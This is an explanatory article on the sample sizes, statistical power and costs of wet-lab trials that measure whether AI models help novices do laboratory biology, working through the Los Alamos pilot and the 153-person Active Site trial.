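# Sample size, cost and statistical power in replications of wet-lab AI uplift trials

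## What a wet-lab uplift trial measures and what statistical power means

A wet-lab uplift trial tests whether an AI model helps people do practical work in a biology laboratory. "Wet-lab" means that participants handle biological materials themselves, rather than answering questions or writing plans. "Uplift" is how much better people perform a task with access to an AI model than with the internet alone. The models are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Biosecurity researchers run these trials because they worry that a model could give an untrained person skills that normally take years of laboratory practice, and that someone might use those skills to make a biological weapon.

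Wet-lab uplift trials are slow, expensive and few. Only three have a published size, and two of those enrolled ten people or fewer. A trial that small can easily miss a real effect, or show a large one by chance. A rerun repeats an earlier trial as closely as is practical to check its result. On the same budget, it is about as small as the original and has the same weakness.

### From question sets to the laboratory

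Researchers began with question sets, which are cheap and can be given to every new model. Models soon did very well on them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the leading model scored 43.8% on one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own fields.

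Such a score describes the model but not the person using it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the companies' tests capture what an amateur could do with a model's help. They may not, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

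Researchers then tested people, at first only on written tasks. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked through such tasks, some with GPT-4 and the internet and some with the internet alone. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Later models helped more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes planning exercises of up to two days in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than an internet-only group and made fewer critical errors. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol.

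An advantage on written questions may not carry over to laboratory work. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction is ready. Many biosecurity specialists have found this reassuring. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in October 2026 that they should not, because the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. Settling this disagreement requires putting novices in a laboratory and counting how many succeed, rather than writing more question sets.

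### How a two-arm trial works

Wet-lab uplift trials take their design from medicine. Researchers recruit people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups, called arms. The LLM arm can use AI models and the internet, while the internet arm can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare how many in each arm succeed. The largest public example is the Active Site trial, named after the research group that ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It had 153 participants, 77 in the LLM arm and 76 in the internet arm (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

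People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, and may be younger, keener or better at science. Random assignment spreads those differences across both arms by chance, so a gap in results too big to be luck must come from the model. This works well with 150 people but badly with ten, because one unusually skilled participant can shift a small arm's results. At Active Site, an independent statistician made the assignment, and the staff running the study could not see the list.

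The internet arm is the baseline for measuring what a model adds to the search engines, textbooks and video tutorials that a determined amateur already has. Keeping this arm free of AI takes some effort because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Active Site blocked LLM tools on participants' devices and on the network, allowed people to read forums but not post, and cut off email and messaging. Even so, 4 of the 76 participants reported occasional AI use in an exit survey. Such use makes the arms more alike and shrinks the measured uplift, although excluding those four participants changed none of the conclusions.

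The trial tests the effect of access to LLMs, whether or not participants make good use of it. Some people in the LLM arm hardly used the models, but they still count in that arm. Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. People who are struggling are probably more likely to quit, so excluding those who quit would partly undo the balance between the arms that random assignment creates.

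Outcomes are usually pass or fail. A sample passes if a measurement clears a threshold that the researchers wrote down beforehand. This leaves little room for judgement but loses some information, since a person who fails at the last step counts the same as one who never got started. Researchers also name one outcome in advance as the primary endpoint, on which they will mainly judge the trial. This matters because a study with five tasks and several ways of scoring each offers dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by luck. Active Site's primary endpoint was completion of all three tasks in a core sequence.

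Scoring can also introduce bias, because someone who knows which arm a sample came from may read a borderline result generously. At Active Site, two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the study intermixed samples from the two arms before anyone scored them. Participants can't be blinded because they know whether they have a chatbot.

### The Los Alamos pilot

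A much smaller study is better for learning the statistics, because a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience took part. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five had the internet alone. All ten attempted a common three-day task with bacteria, in which each day's work depended on the previous day's. Anyone who failed could try a second time. At the end, the team tested the samples in the laboratory to check whether they contained the intended product.

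| Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The last row is lower than the one above it because one person in each arm got through all three days and still had no detectable product. (In their text Romero-Severson and colleagues mention one extra internet-arm success on the second attempt. Their results table has two, which is the number that fits their own total of three.)

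The *base rate* is the share of the internet arm that succeeds. On the first attempt it was one in five, or 20%. The *risk ratio* is the success rate in the LLM arm divided by the base rate. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. A risk ratio of 1 means no effect.

The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of success rates. In the LLM arm, three people finished and two did not, so the odds were 1.5. In the internet arm, one finished and four did not, so the odds were 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, while the ratio of success rates is 3, so reading the odds ratio as "six times as likely to succeed" doubles the effect. The two measures are close only when success is rare. UK AISI's figure of 4.7 for written protocols is also an odds ratio, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded.

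The table also shows why trials need a primary endpoint. Without one, people can raise alarm by quoting the first row, where the model triples success, or offer reassurance by quoting the second, where one more person succeeds with the model.

### What ten people can show

Fisher's exact test, a standard tool for small pass/fail trials, gives the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the model as three successes against one. It assumes that the model made no difference, so the four people who finished on the first attempt would have finished in either arm. There are 210 ways to distribute four finishers among ten places, five in each arm. Exactly three finishers land in the LLM arm in 50 of them, and all four do in another 5. Luck therefore gives a result at least this favourable to the model in 55 of 210 cases, or 26%.

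That 26% is the *p-value*. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below a *significance level* they chose beforehand, usually 5%. At that level, a trial of a model that has no effect will give a false alarm at most one time in twenty. The pilot's first-attempt result is far from significant. The p-value for the other two rows of the table is 50%. These p-values are one-sided, meaning they count only improvement, as in the main analysis by Hong and colleagues. A two-sided test, which also counts harm, gives 52% for the first row.

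These results are not evidence that the model was useless. A *confidence interval* gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and a method for calculating 95% intervals should capture the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100. For the first-attempt result, the exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to about 390. For the difference in success rates, which is easier to picture, Newcombe's method, a common approximation, gives a range from 16 percentage points in the internet arm's favour to 73 points in the LLM arm's favour. The data are therefore compatible both with a model that hinders people and with one that enables nearly all novices to finish a task most would otherwise fail, and a trial of ten people is too small to distinguish between the two.

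Suppose a company had decided before the study that it would change its safeguards if the gain was at least 20 points. Those 20 points would be its *margin*, the smallest uplift that matters for the decision. The pilot's interval contains zero, the margin and values well above the margin, so the result is *inconclusive*. It would have been inconclusive for almost any margin the company might have picked.

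*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result if the true effect has a stated size, and it can be calculated before the trial starts. With five people per arm and a one-sided test at the 5% level, only three outcomes are significant in the model's favour: no successes in the control arm against four in the model arm, none against five, and one against five. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, about 14% of trials would give one of these outcomes. A trial of this size would therefore miss a tripling of the success rate about six times in seven. A rerun with ten new participants would have the same power.

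Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. The smallest true effect that a trial would detect with that power is its *minimum detectable effect*. At a base rate of 20%, the Los Alamos pilot had no minimum detectable effect. Even if everyone in the LLM arm were certain to succeed, the result would be significant only 74% of the time, because in the other 26% of trials two or more people in the internet arm would also succeed.

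### Helpful staff and an easy task

Besides having few participants, the pilot had experts help people who got stuck, for instance with wording another prompt, so that each person would get through as much of the task as possible. This is sensible in a pilot meant to find out where a procedure breaks down, but it distorts the comparison between the arms, and the direction of the distortion is unclear. If people in the internet arm got stuck more often, the experts would have helped them more, which would have narrowed the gap between the arms. Help with prompts may have widened the gap, because it gave the LLM arm an expert's sense of what to ask. The pilot therefore compared a model plus an expert with the internet plus an expert, whereas a novice working alone has no expert to help.

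The second attempts also look uneven. The results table has no day-one entry for two of the four internet participants who tried again, so they seem to have resumed at day two. Both ChatGPT participants who tried again repeated day one. This is a reason to give the first-attempt figures more weight than the second-attempt figures, though neither set may deserve much weight.

The task was also fairly easy. The base rate reached 60% within two attempts, and at that level the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.67, because at most all five people in an arm can succeed. Power also falls sharply, and even the imaginary perfect model would produce a significant result in only about 9% of ten-person trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that significance testing suits such studies at all, but they recognise the problem. They want tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and they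 warn that the help from staff makes their own control group's success rate hard to interpret.

Following that advice can make a task too hard. If nearly everyone fails with or without a model, there are few successes to compare. This happened in the Active Site trial, where only about 6% of participants completed the core sequence.

### The public studies

| Study | Date | Participants | Tasks | Reported outcome |
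|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot | Run in 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory protocols | No sign of uplift; both groups did well |
| Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues | Reported December 2025 | 10 | Three-day bacterial task | 1 of 5 against 3 of 5 on the first attempt |
| UK AISI internal studies | Reported December 2025 | Not published | "Hard" wet-lab tasks | Novices with an LLM could succeed |
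| Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues | Run June–August 2025 | 153 | Five molecular biology tasks | No significant difference on the primary endpoint |

Anthropic's pilot had the same problem as Los Alamos, but more clearly. All the participants did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, so a model had almost no room to help. If the eight participants were split evenly, the result could be statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeeded and all four in the other failed. Anthropic says the pilot was not strong evidence for or against uplift, but it concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people suppose. It later co-sponsored a larger study.

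The UK AISI studies are the hardest to weigh because the institute has published neither the number of participants nor a success rate for people without a model, so readers cannot calculate uplift. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an LLM, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The link with heavier use is weak evidence of uplift because nobody randomly assigned participants to ask more questions, and those who did may simply have been more persistent. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in their cell culture task and did not find it.

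Work from the autumn of 2026 still relies on the Active Site trial. In their September review, Chan and colleagues cite it as the only randomized study of novices doing laboratory tasks. They also cite a written-task study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group, but caution against comparing such figures directly because the studies measure different things. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the Active Site participants' chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This finding helps explain the 2025 result but adds no participants. Companies and governments may also have run confidential trials whose size outsiders do not know.

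## What the largest trial could and could not detect

The Active Site trial was fifteen times the size of the Los Alamos pilot, and its designers expected it to have a 90% chance of detecting their target effect. On the primary endpoint, nine of the 153 participants succeeded, five in the internet arm and four in the LLM arm. Nine successes are too few to distinguish a model that doesn't help from one that doubles a novice's chance of success. There were so few mainly because the base rate of success was only slightly more than a third of what the team had expected.

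### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants came from the Boston area, and about four in five were undergraduates. Half studied a biology-related subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (156 hours). Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and described each task only by its goal. Participants had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

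Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment, so the arms did not differ in training. People in the LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Two new models came out during the trial and the participants got those as well, one of them four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of mid-2025 models rather than to any single one.

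The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. The primary endpoint was based on the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. The tasks were not independent tests, because participants who started slowly had less time for later ones. Micropipetting came first, and participants who kept failing it could move on only after ten days. They had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and RNA quantification did not open until session 23.

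The 25 dropouts and poor attenders, whom Hong and colleagues counted as failures, were spread evenly, with 12 in the internet arm and 13 in the LLM arm. (A pass earned before leaving seems to have counted. The cell culture totals include two people in each arm who are missing from the count of full attenders.)

| Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
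| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

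If the model had no effect, chance alone would give a result at least this favourable to it on the primary endpoint about three times in four. The interval for the risk ratio is wide enough to include both a model that cuts a novice's chances to a quarter and one that multiplies them by two and a half. If a single success had occurred in the LLM arm instead of the internet arm, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79, and the trial would have appeared to favour the model.

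The result is more precise in percentage points, where the 95% interval runs from 9.9 points in the internet arm's favour to 6.9 points in the LLM arm's favour. The data also allow a ratio of 2.6, but only if the true base rate is well below the observed 6.6%, with perhaps 3% succeeding without a model and 8% or 9% with one. The trial is strong evidence against the 21.6-point gain that the team had planned for, so it was reasonable for the team to claim, in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, "some confidence" that there was no large effect. But a doubling from a low base remains quite possible.

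The model looks most useful in cell culture. The difference of 13.5 points narrowly misses significance in the full analysis (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 in the LLM arm passed, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet arm, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Leaving out the people who stopped coming partly undoes the random assignment, although they could hardly have benefited from a model. Hong and colleagues also made no adjustment for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measures a distinct skill. With six outcomes and two ways of counting participants, one p-value of 0.025 would not be very surprising even if the model had no effect. The result is still a promising lead, and the LLM arm also passed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

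### How the team arrived at 75 people per arm

A team planning a trial has to guess the success rate with and without the model. Hong and colleagues took their guesses from pilot simulations of the core tasks. The pass rates were 53% with the internet alone and 58% with an LLM for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production.

If passing one task told you nothing about passing another, the chance of passing all three would be the product of the rates. For the internet arm that is 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13.0%. The team thought this too pessimistic, because someone who is good at growing cells is probably also good at getting them to produce a virus. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between those two tasks and none with cloning. When two tasks have pass rates a and b and a correlation of ρ, the chance of passing both is

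ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)].

For cell culture and virus production, ab is 0.2226 and the square-root term is 0.2463. The chance of passing both is therefore 0.2226 + 0.40 × 0.2463 = 0.321. Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%, the base rate in the team's plan. The same steps give 39.4% for the LLM arm. The published figure is 40.4%, but the discrepancy makes little difference to what follows.

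The next step turns two success rates into a number of people. Call the true rates p₀ in the internet arm and p₁ in the LLM arm, and put n people in each. The difference that a trial observes will vary by luck around the true difference, p₁ − p₀. The typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is

√{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}.

A result is significant if the observed difference is more than z_α standard errors above zero. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645. If the true difference were exactly that large, luck would push the observed one below the line half the time, and power would be only 50%. To do better, the true difference has to be larger by a further z_β standard errors, which is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.282 for 90%. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to z_α + z_β standard errors and solving for n gives the usual sample-size formula:

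n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 73 people per arm at 90% power. A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold, gives the 75 that Hong and colleagues report. They aimed to recruit 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and recruited 153.

That allowance was rather small. If 16% of participants drop out and count as failures, but would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the expected success rates fall from 18.8% and 40.4% to about 16% and 34%. Power then drops from about 91% to about 84%, a modest loss that would not have spoiled the trial on its own.

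### Why the base rate was so far off

The pilots suggested a base rate of 53% for cell culture, close to the 55.3% the trial found. Hong and colleagues write that success at this task was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their own power calculation. The pilot estimates for the other two tasks were far too high. The trial found 18% instead of 58.5% for cloning, and 12% instead of 42% for virus production.

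An endpoint that requires success on several tasks magnifies errors like these, because the errors in the estimated rates compound. If the pilot estimates were only 10 points too high on each task, the true rates would be 43%, 48.5% and 32%. With the same correlation between tasks, the chance of passing all three would fall from 18.8% to 11.2%, a drop of two fifths.

The observed base rate for passing all three tasks was higher than the separate task rates would suggest. Nine people in the internet arm passed virus production, and presumably all nine had also passed cell culture, since they had to succeed at that first. If cloning had been unrelated to the other tasks, as the plan assumed, about 18% of those nine, or one or two people, would also have passed it, but five did. The pattern was weaker in the LLM arm, where four people passed all three tasks and independence would predict about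 two. A few participants seem to have been good at all of the tasks. Without them, the trial might have ended with three or four successes across both arms instead of nine.

On this endpoint, a trial of 153 people had the same weakness as a trial of ten. Active Site says one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

### What the forecasters expected

During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 12% success in the internet arm and 27% in the LLM arm. These forecasts were much lower than the pilot figures but still higher than the actual results.

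If the forecasters had been right, the trial would have had about 76% power under the test used for planning and about 70% under the stricter test the team eventually used. Reaching 90% power would have taken about 115 people per arm instead of 75. The forecasts arrived too late to change the design, because Active Site did not approach the institute until August 2025.

The three groups of forecasters differed a good deal:

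| Forecasters | Internet arm | LLM arm | Approximate power of the trial if they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 45% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 36% |

(The power figures use the planning test. The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups.)

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also came closest here. If their forecasts were right, the trial was more likely to miss the effect than to detect it. They expected the model to double the success rate, which is a large effect by most standards, but from a low base rate. The virologists expected a much higher base rate and a smaller relative gain, which would have given the trial even less power. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy.

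Forecasts of this kind tend to be too high. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined more than 53,000 predictions about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, and expertise in the relevant field did not make them more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists also overestimated how well interventions in their own field work. Neither paper is about laboratories, so the parallel is suggestive at best. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, so a planner should probably shrink forecasts rather than ignore them.

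Other reasons are particular to this trial. Hong and colleagues say the tasks were harder for novices than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested. Virologists may not foresee how many ways a novice can fail at tasks they do every week. The models also failed to help with cloning, where the pilots had suggested they would help most. In the pilots, an LLM added 27 percentage points to the cloning pass rate, but in the trial the LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm.

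Rodriguez and colleagues looked into why. Of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials for cloning, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. This rate may overstate how well the others would have done with the right materials and method, since people who choose the right materials are probably more capable in general. But it suggests that the pilots' optimistic results for cloning depended on advice that mid-2025 models often got wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A trial with newer models could therefore have a much higher success rate in the LLM arm, but there would be no similar reason to expect improvement in the internet arm.

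### The effects that were within reach

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the observed base rate of 6.6%. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the LLM arm. The trial would have missed a near doubling in the number of successful novices about two times in three.

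Even these figures look optimistic, because the team changed the statistical test. They had registered a z-test, which is the basis for the formula above. It assumes that the observed difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when each arm has only a handful of successes. Before finding out who was in which arm, the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need that approximation. This was the right decision, but Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. An exact calculation for this test gives power of about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3. With five successes in the internet arm, the LLM arm needed 13 for a significant result and had four.

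The table gives the number of people needed per arm for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test. The last column is an estimate for Fisher's test using a standard correction to the formula.

| Comparison | Internet arm | LLM arm | People per arm, by the formula | People per arm, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 53 | 63 |
| Median forecasts | 12% | 27% | 84 | 98 |
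| Tripling of the observed base rate | 6.6% | 19.8% | 79 | 95 |
| Doubling | 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 | 280 |
| 1.4-fold rise | 6.6% | 9.2% | 1,290 | 1,370 |
| Observed cell culture difference | 55.3% | 68.8% | 157 | 170 |

For the doubling, p₀ = 0.066 and p₁ = 0.132, so the term in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762 and the squared difference is 0.066², or 0.00436. For 80% power, (z_α + z_β)² is 6.18. The formula gives 6.18 × 0.1762 / 0.00436, or about 250 people per arm. A trial of that size would be more than three times as large as the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR.

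A 1.4-fold rise is close to the average uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated when they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis. Detecting it on the primary endpoint would take about 2,600 novices by the formula, and more with Fisher's test, so no one is likely to run that trial. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

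Given its sample size, the trial's minimum detectable effect was a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 21%, a gain of nearly 15 percentage points, using Fisher's test and 80% power. A trial of this design would probably detect the 15-point gain that METR uses as its example of the larger uplift a future trial might find, but it would have little chance of detecting the smaller changes that forecasters now expect. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the LLM arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Distinguishing 11% from 6.6% takes about 510 people per arm by the formula.

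The cell culture result came closer to significance, with an observed difference of 13.5 points and a p-value of 0.059. If the true difference is also 13.5 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time. A p-value like this one might occur fairly often with a real effect of that size, and less often with no effect.

All these figures depend on an uncertain base rate. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to about 14%. Detecting a doubling would take more than 600 people per arm at the bottom of that range and about 100 at the top, so the published result leaves the required size of a rerun uncertain by a factor of about six.

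### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

For most practical purposes, success rates near 50% are best for detecting differences. Active Site gives this as the reason that individual tasks were more informative than the full sequence. But random variation in a success rate is also greatest at 50%, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum. By the formula, detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes about 310 people per arm, while a rise from 5% to 15% takes only about 110. If models always added 10 percentage points, hard tasks would be better for detecting the difference.

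Models probably don't work like that. On a task that 5% of novices can complete, a bit of good advice may get another few percent over the line, while the same advice on a task of middling difficulty may tip many people who were close to succeeding. The odds ratio is one reasonable way to hold the amount of help constant while the difficulty changes. Here is how many people are needed to detect an odds ratio of 2 at different base rates, again by the formula and with 80% power:

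| Internet arm | LLM arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 400 |
| 20% | 33% | 130 |
| 40% | 57% | 100 |
| 60% | 75% | 120 |
| 80% | 89% | 200 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 760 |

A trial needs the fewest participants when the base rate is moderate. The required sample size changes little between base rates of about 20% and 60%, but rises quickly outside that range.

When pass rates are very low, they miss most of the model's help because it doesn't get people all the way to a pass. For this reason, Hong and colleagues also scored intermediate steps, and found the LLM arm ahead on 21 of 22.

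On easy tasks, high pass rates without a model limit the uplift a trial can detect, as in the Los Alamos pilot. In the micropipetting task, 78% of the internet arm eventually passed, so even a perfect model could have raised the pass rate by a factor of 1.29 at most. The trial observed a factor of 1.05. Giving people unlimited attempts over eight weeks makes this problem worse, because persistence can replace good advice. The median successful participant took eight attempts at micropipetting with the internet alone and five with an LLM, a difference that the pass rate does not reflect.

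An endpoint that requires passing several tasks has a lower base rate than a single task, but it can still need fewer participants because the model's effects on the tasks multiply. Suppose that three tasks are unrelated, that 55% of the internet arm passes each one, and that a model multiplies each pass rate by 1.25, as the trial observed for cell culture. Detecting this effect on one task takes about 150 people per arm. The chance of passing all three rises from 17% to 32%, and detecting that takes only about 90 per arm.

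The combined endpoint loses its advantage when the tasks are harder or the help is uneven. If only 30% of people pass each task without the model, and the model again multiplies each rate by 1.25, a trial needs about 490 people per arm to test one task and about 710 to test all three together. If the pass rates are 55% but the model helps with only one of the three tasks, the combined endpoint needs almost 1,100 people per arm, while testing the helped task alone would need 150. The Active Site trial had both problems. Cloning and virus production were very hard, and the one clear sign of help was on cell culture.

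The argument for keeping the combined endpoint is that it comes closer to the question people care about, since a novice who can grow cells but cannot do the rest has not completed the workflow. Active Site makes this point and concedes that the individual tasks are less direct proxies for success from start to finish. However, the combined endpoint gives a team little statistical power, while the individual tasks give more, and no statistical method removes this trade-off.

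The Los Alamos researchers advise choosing tasks that almost nobody can do without a model. This works well when the true base rate is zero. If nobody among 76 people in the internet arm succeeds, five successes among 77 in the LLM arm are enough for statistical significance. A trial of that size would have 80% power if the model enabled about 9% of novices to do something otherwise impossible for them. That may be just the kind of effect to look for in a safety evaluation. The advice fails when the base rate is merely low and the model raises it by a modest factor, which is how mid-2025 models seem to have worked if they helped at all.

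A planner therefore needs a good estimate of the base rate before choosing the task, and Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots to get one, or longer trials that give participants time to finish. A pilot with 20 novices in the internet arm would be too small to estimate the base rate reliably. If the true rate were 6.6%, about a quarter of such pilots would have no successes, and the team might reasonably think that the task was impossible without a model. About one in seven would have three or more, which suggests a base rate of 15% or higher, and a team that planned its trial around that figure would end up with roughly as little statistical power as Active Site had.

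## What a rerun costs in money, people and time

A rerun of the Active Site trial would need about 560 novices instead of 153 to detect a doubling on its primary endpoint. A team that already has a laboratory and working tasks could probably do this for $3.4 million to $5.3 million. Copying the whole trial at four new sites would cost about $7 million. These estimates are rough because no team seems to have published an itemised budget for a wet-lab trial. They rest mainly on Luca Righetti's statement that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti helped run the trial and wrote about it for METR.

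### Where the money goes

The trial scheduled 156 hours for each of its 153 participants, or about 24,000 hours at the bench. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so they worked about 22,600 hours in total. Dividing $1.9 million by 153 gives about $12,400 per participant, or $80 per scheduled hour.

| Item | What the Active Site trial used | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
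| Participants | 153 people on hourly pay plus a bonus | With every person |
| Laboratory | A biosafety level 2 laboratory for eight weeks | In steps, whenever the room is full |
| Materials | Supplies for unlimited attempts at each task | With every attempt |
| Scoring | Blinded measurement of the samples | With every sample |
| Ethics and biosafety | A review board and a biosafety committee | Hardly at all |
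| Staff | Four people for over a year, plus safety officers and coordinators | Slowly |

Hong and colleagues don't give the rate of pay, but a later advert allows a rough estimate. Active Site's advert *Research Protocol Technician* offered $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400 for eight weeks of similar work in the summer of 2026. At those rates, each participant would earn between $4,300 and $6,500 for 156 hours, and 153 participants would cost $660,000 to $990,000, or between a third and a half of the whole budget. The true figure for 2025 was probably somewhat lower, because people who left early stopped earning and the rate may have risen since.

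The longer trials that Hong and colleagues suggest would cost more per person. Active Site's advert *Molecular Biology Associate* offered $30 an hour and a $2,000 bonus for 12 or 16 weeks in autumn 2026. The part-time hours suggest, but don't prove, that these recruits would be study participants. If so, each would earn roughly $9,000 to $11,000.

Biosafety level 2 is the standard for laboratories that handle moderately hazardous biological material. The two arms worked in separate spaces so they could not help each other, and the team ran morning and afternoon shifts to fit everyone in. Safety officers watched throughout. The ethics board had to approve the original protocol and every amendment, and the team was already amending the protocol on the second day, when too few people were passing the first task.

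Scoring cost more than in a trial with one final exam, because staff had to measure the samples from every attempt. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code, and an independent committee of three decided who had attended enough sessions to count as following the protocol.

The AI is probably one of the smaller expenses. The heaviest user in the LLM arm consumed 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that companies bill by), which would have cost perhaps a few hundred dollars at mid-2025 prices.

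Apart from participant pay, staff are likely to be the largest cost. Righetti counts four people who worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. Much of the work, such as designing and piloting the tasks, getting approvals and recruiting, happens before any participant arrives. Active Site's advert for a research associate describes a job made up of running pilot experiments, preparing biological materials and evaluating study samples.

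The $1.9 million may not cover all the help the trial received. Hong and colleagues thank a ten-member advisory board, staff at six AI companies who helped with design and operations, and many suppliers who contributed to recruitment, space, equipment and training. They don't say which of these they paid. A team without the same contacts might have to pay for help that Active Site got cheaply or for free.

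### Fixed costs and the cost of one more person

A simple model separates the costs that a team pays once from those that grow with the number of people:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per participant × number of participants)

The published total doesn't separate the fixed cost from the cost per participant, so a planner has to assume one to estimate the other. If each participant costs $5,000, which covers pay near the bottom of the 2026 range and several hundred dollars of materials, the 153 participants account for $765,000 and the fixed cost is about $1.14 million. If each costs $9,000, which covers pay at the top of the range and $2,500 for materials, scoring and supervision, the fixed cost is about $520,000. Paying four people for over a year would use up most or all of that $520,000, so the true cost per participant is unlikely to be much above $9,000.

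Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed. This fits the lower assumption, under which fixed costs are 60% of the total, but not the higher one, under which they are 27%. Righetti is also referring to adding another AI model for existing participants, which is cheap but doesn't make the arms any larger. A separate arm for the new model would need new participants.

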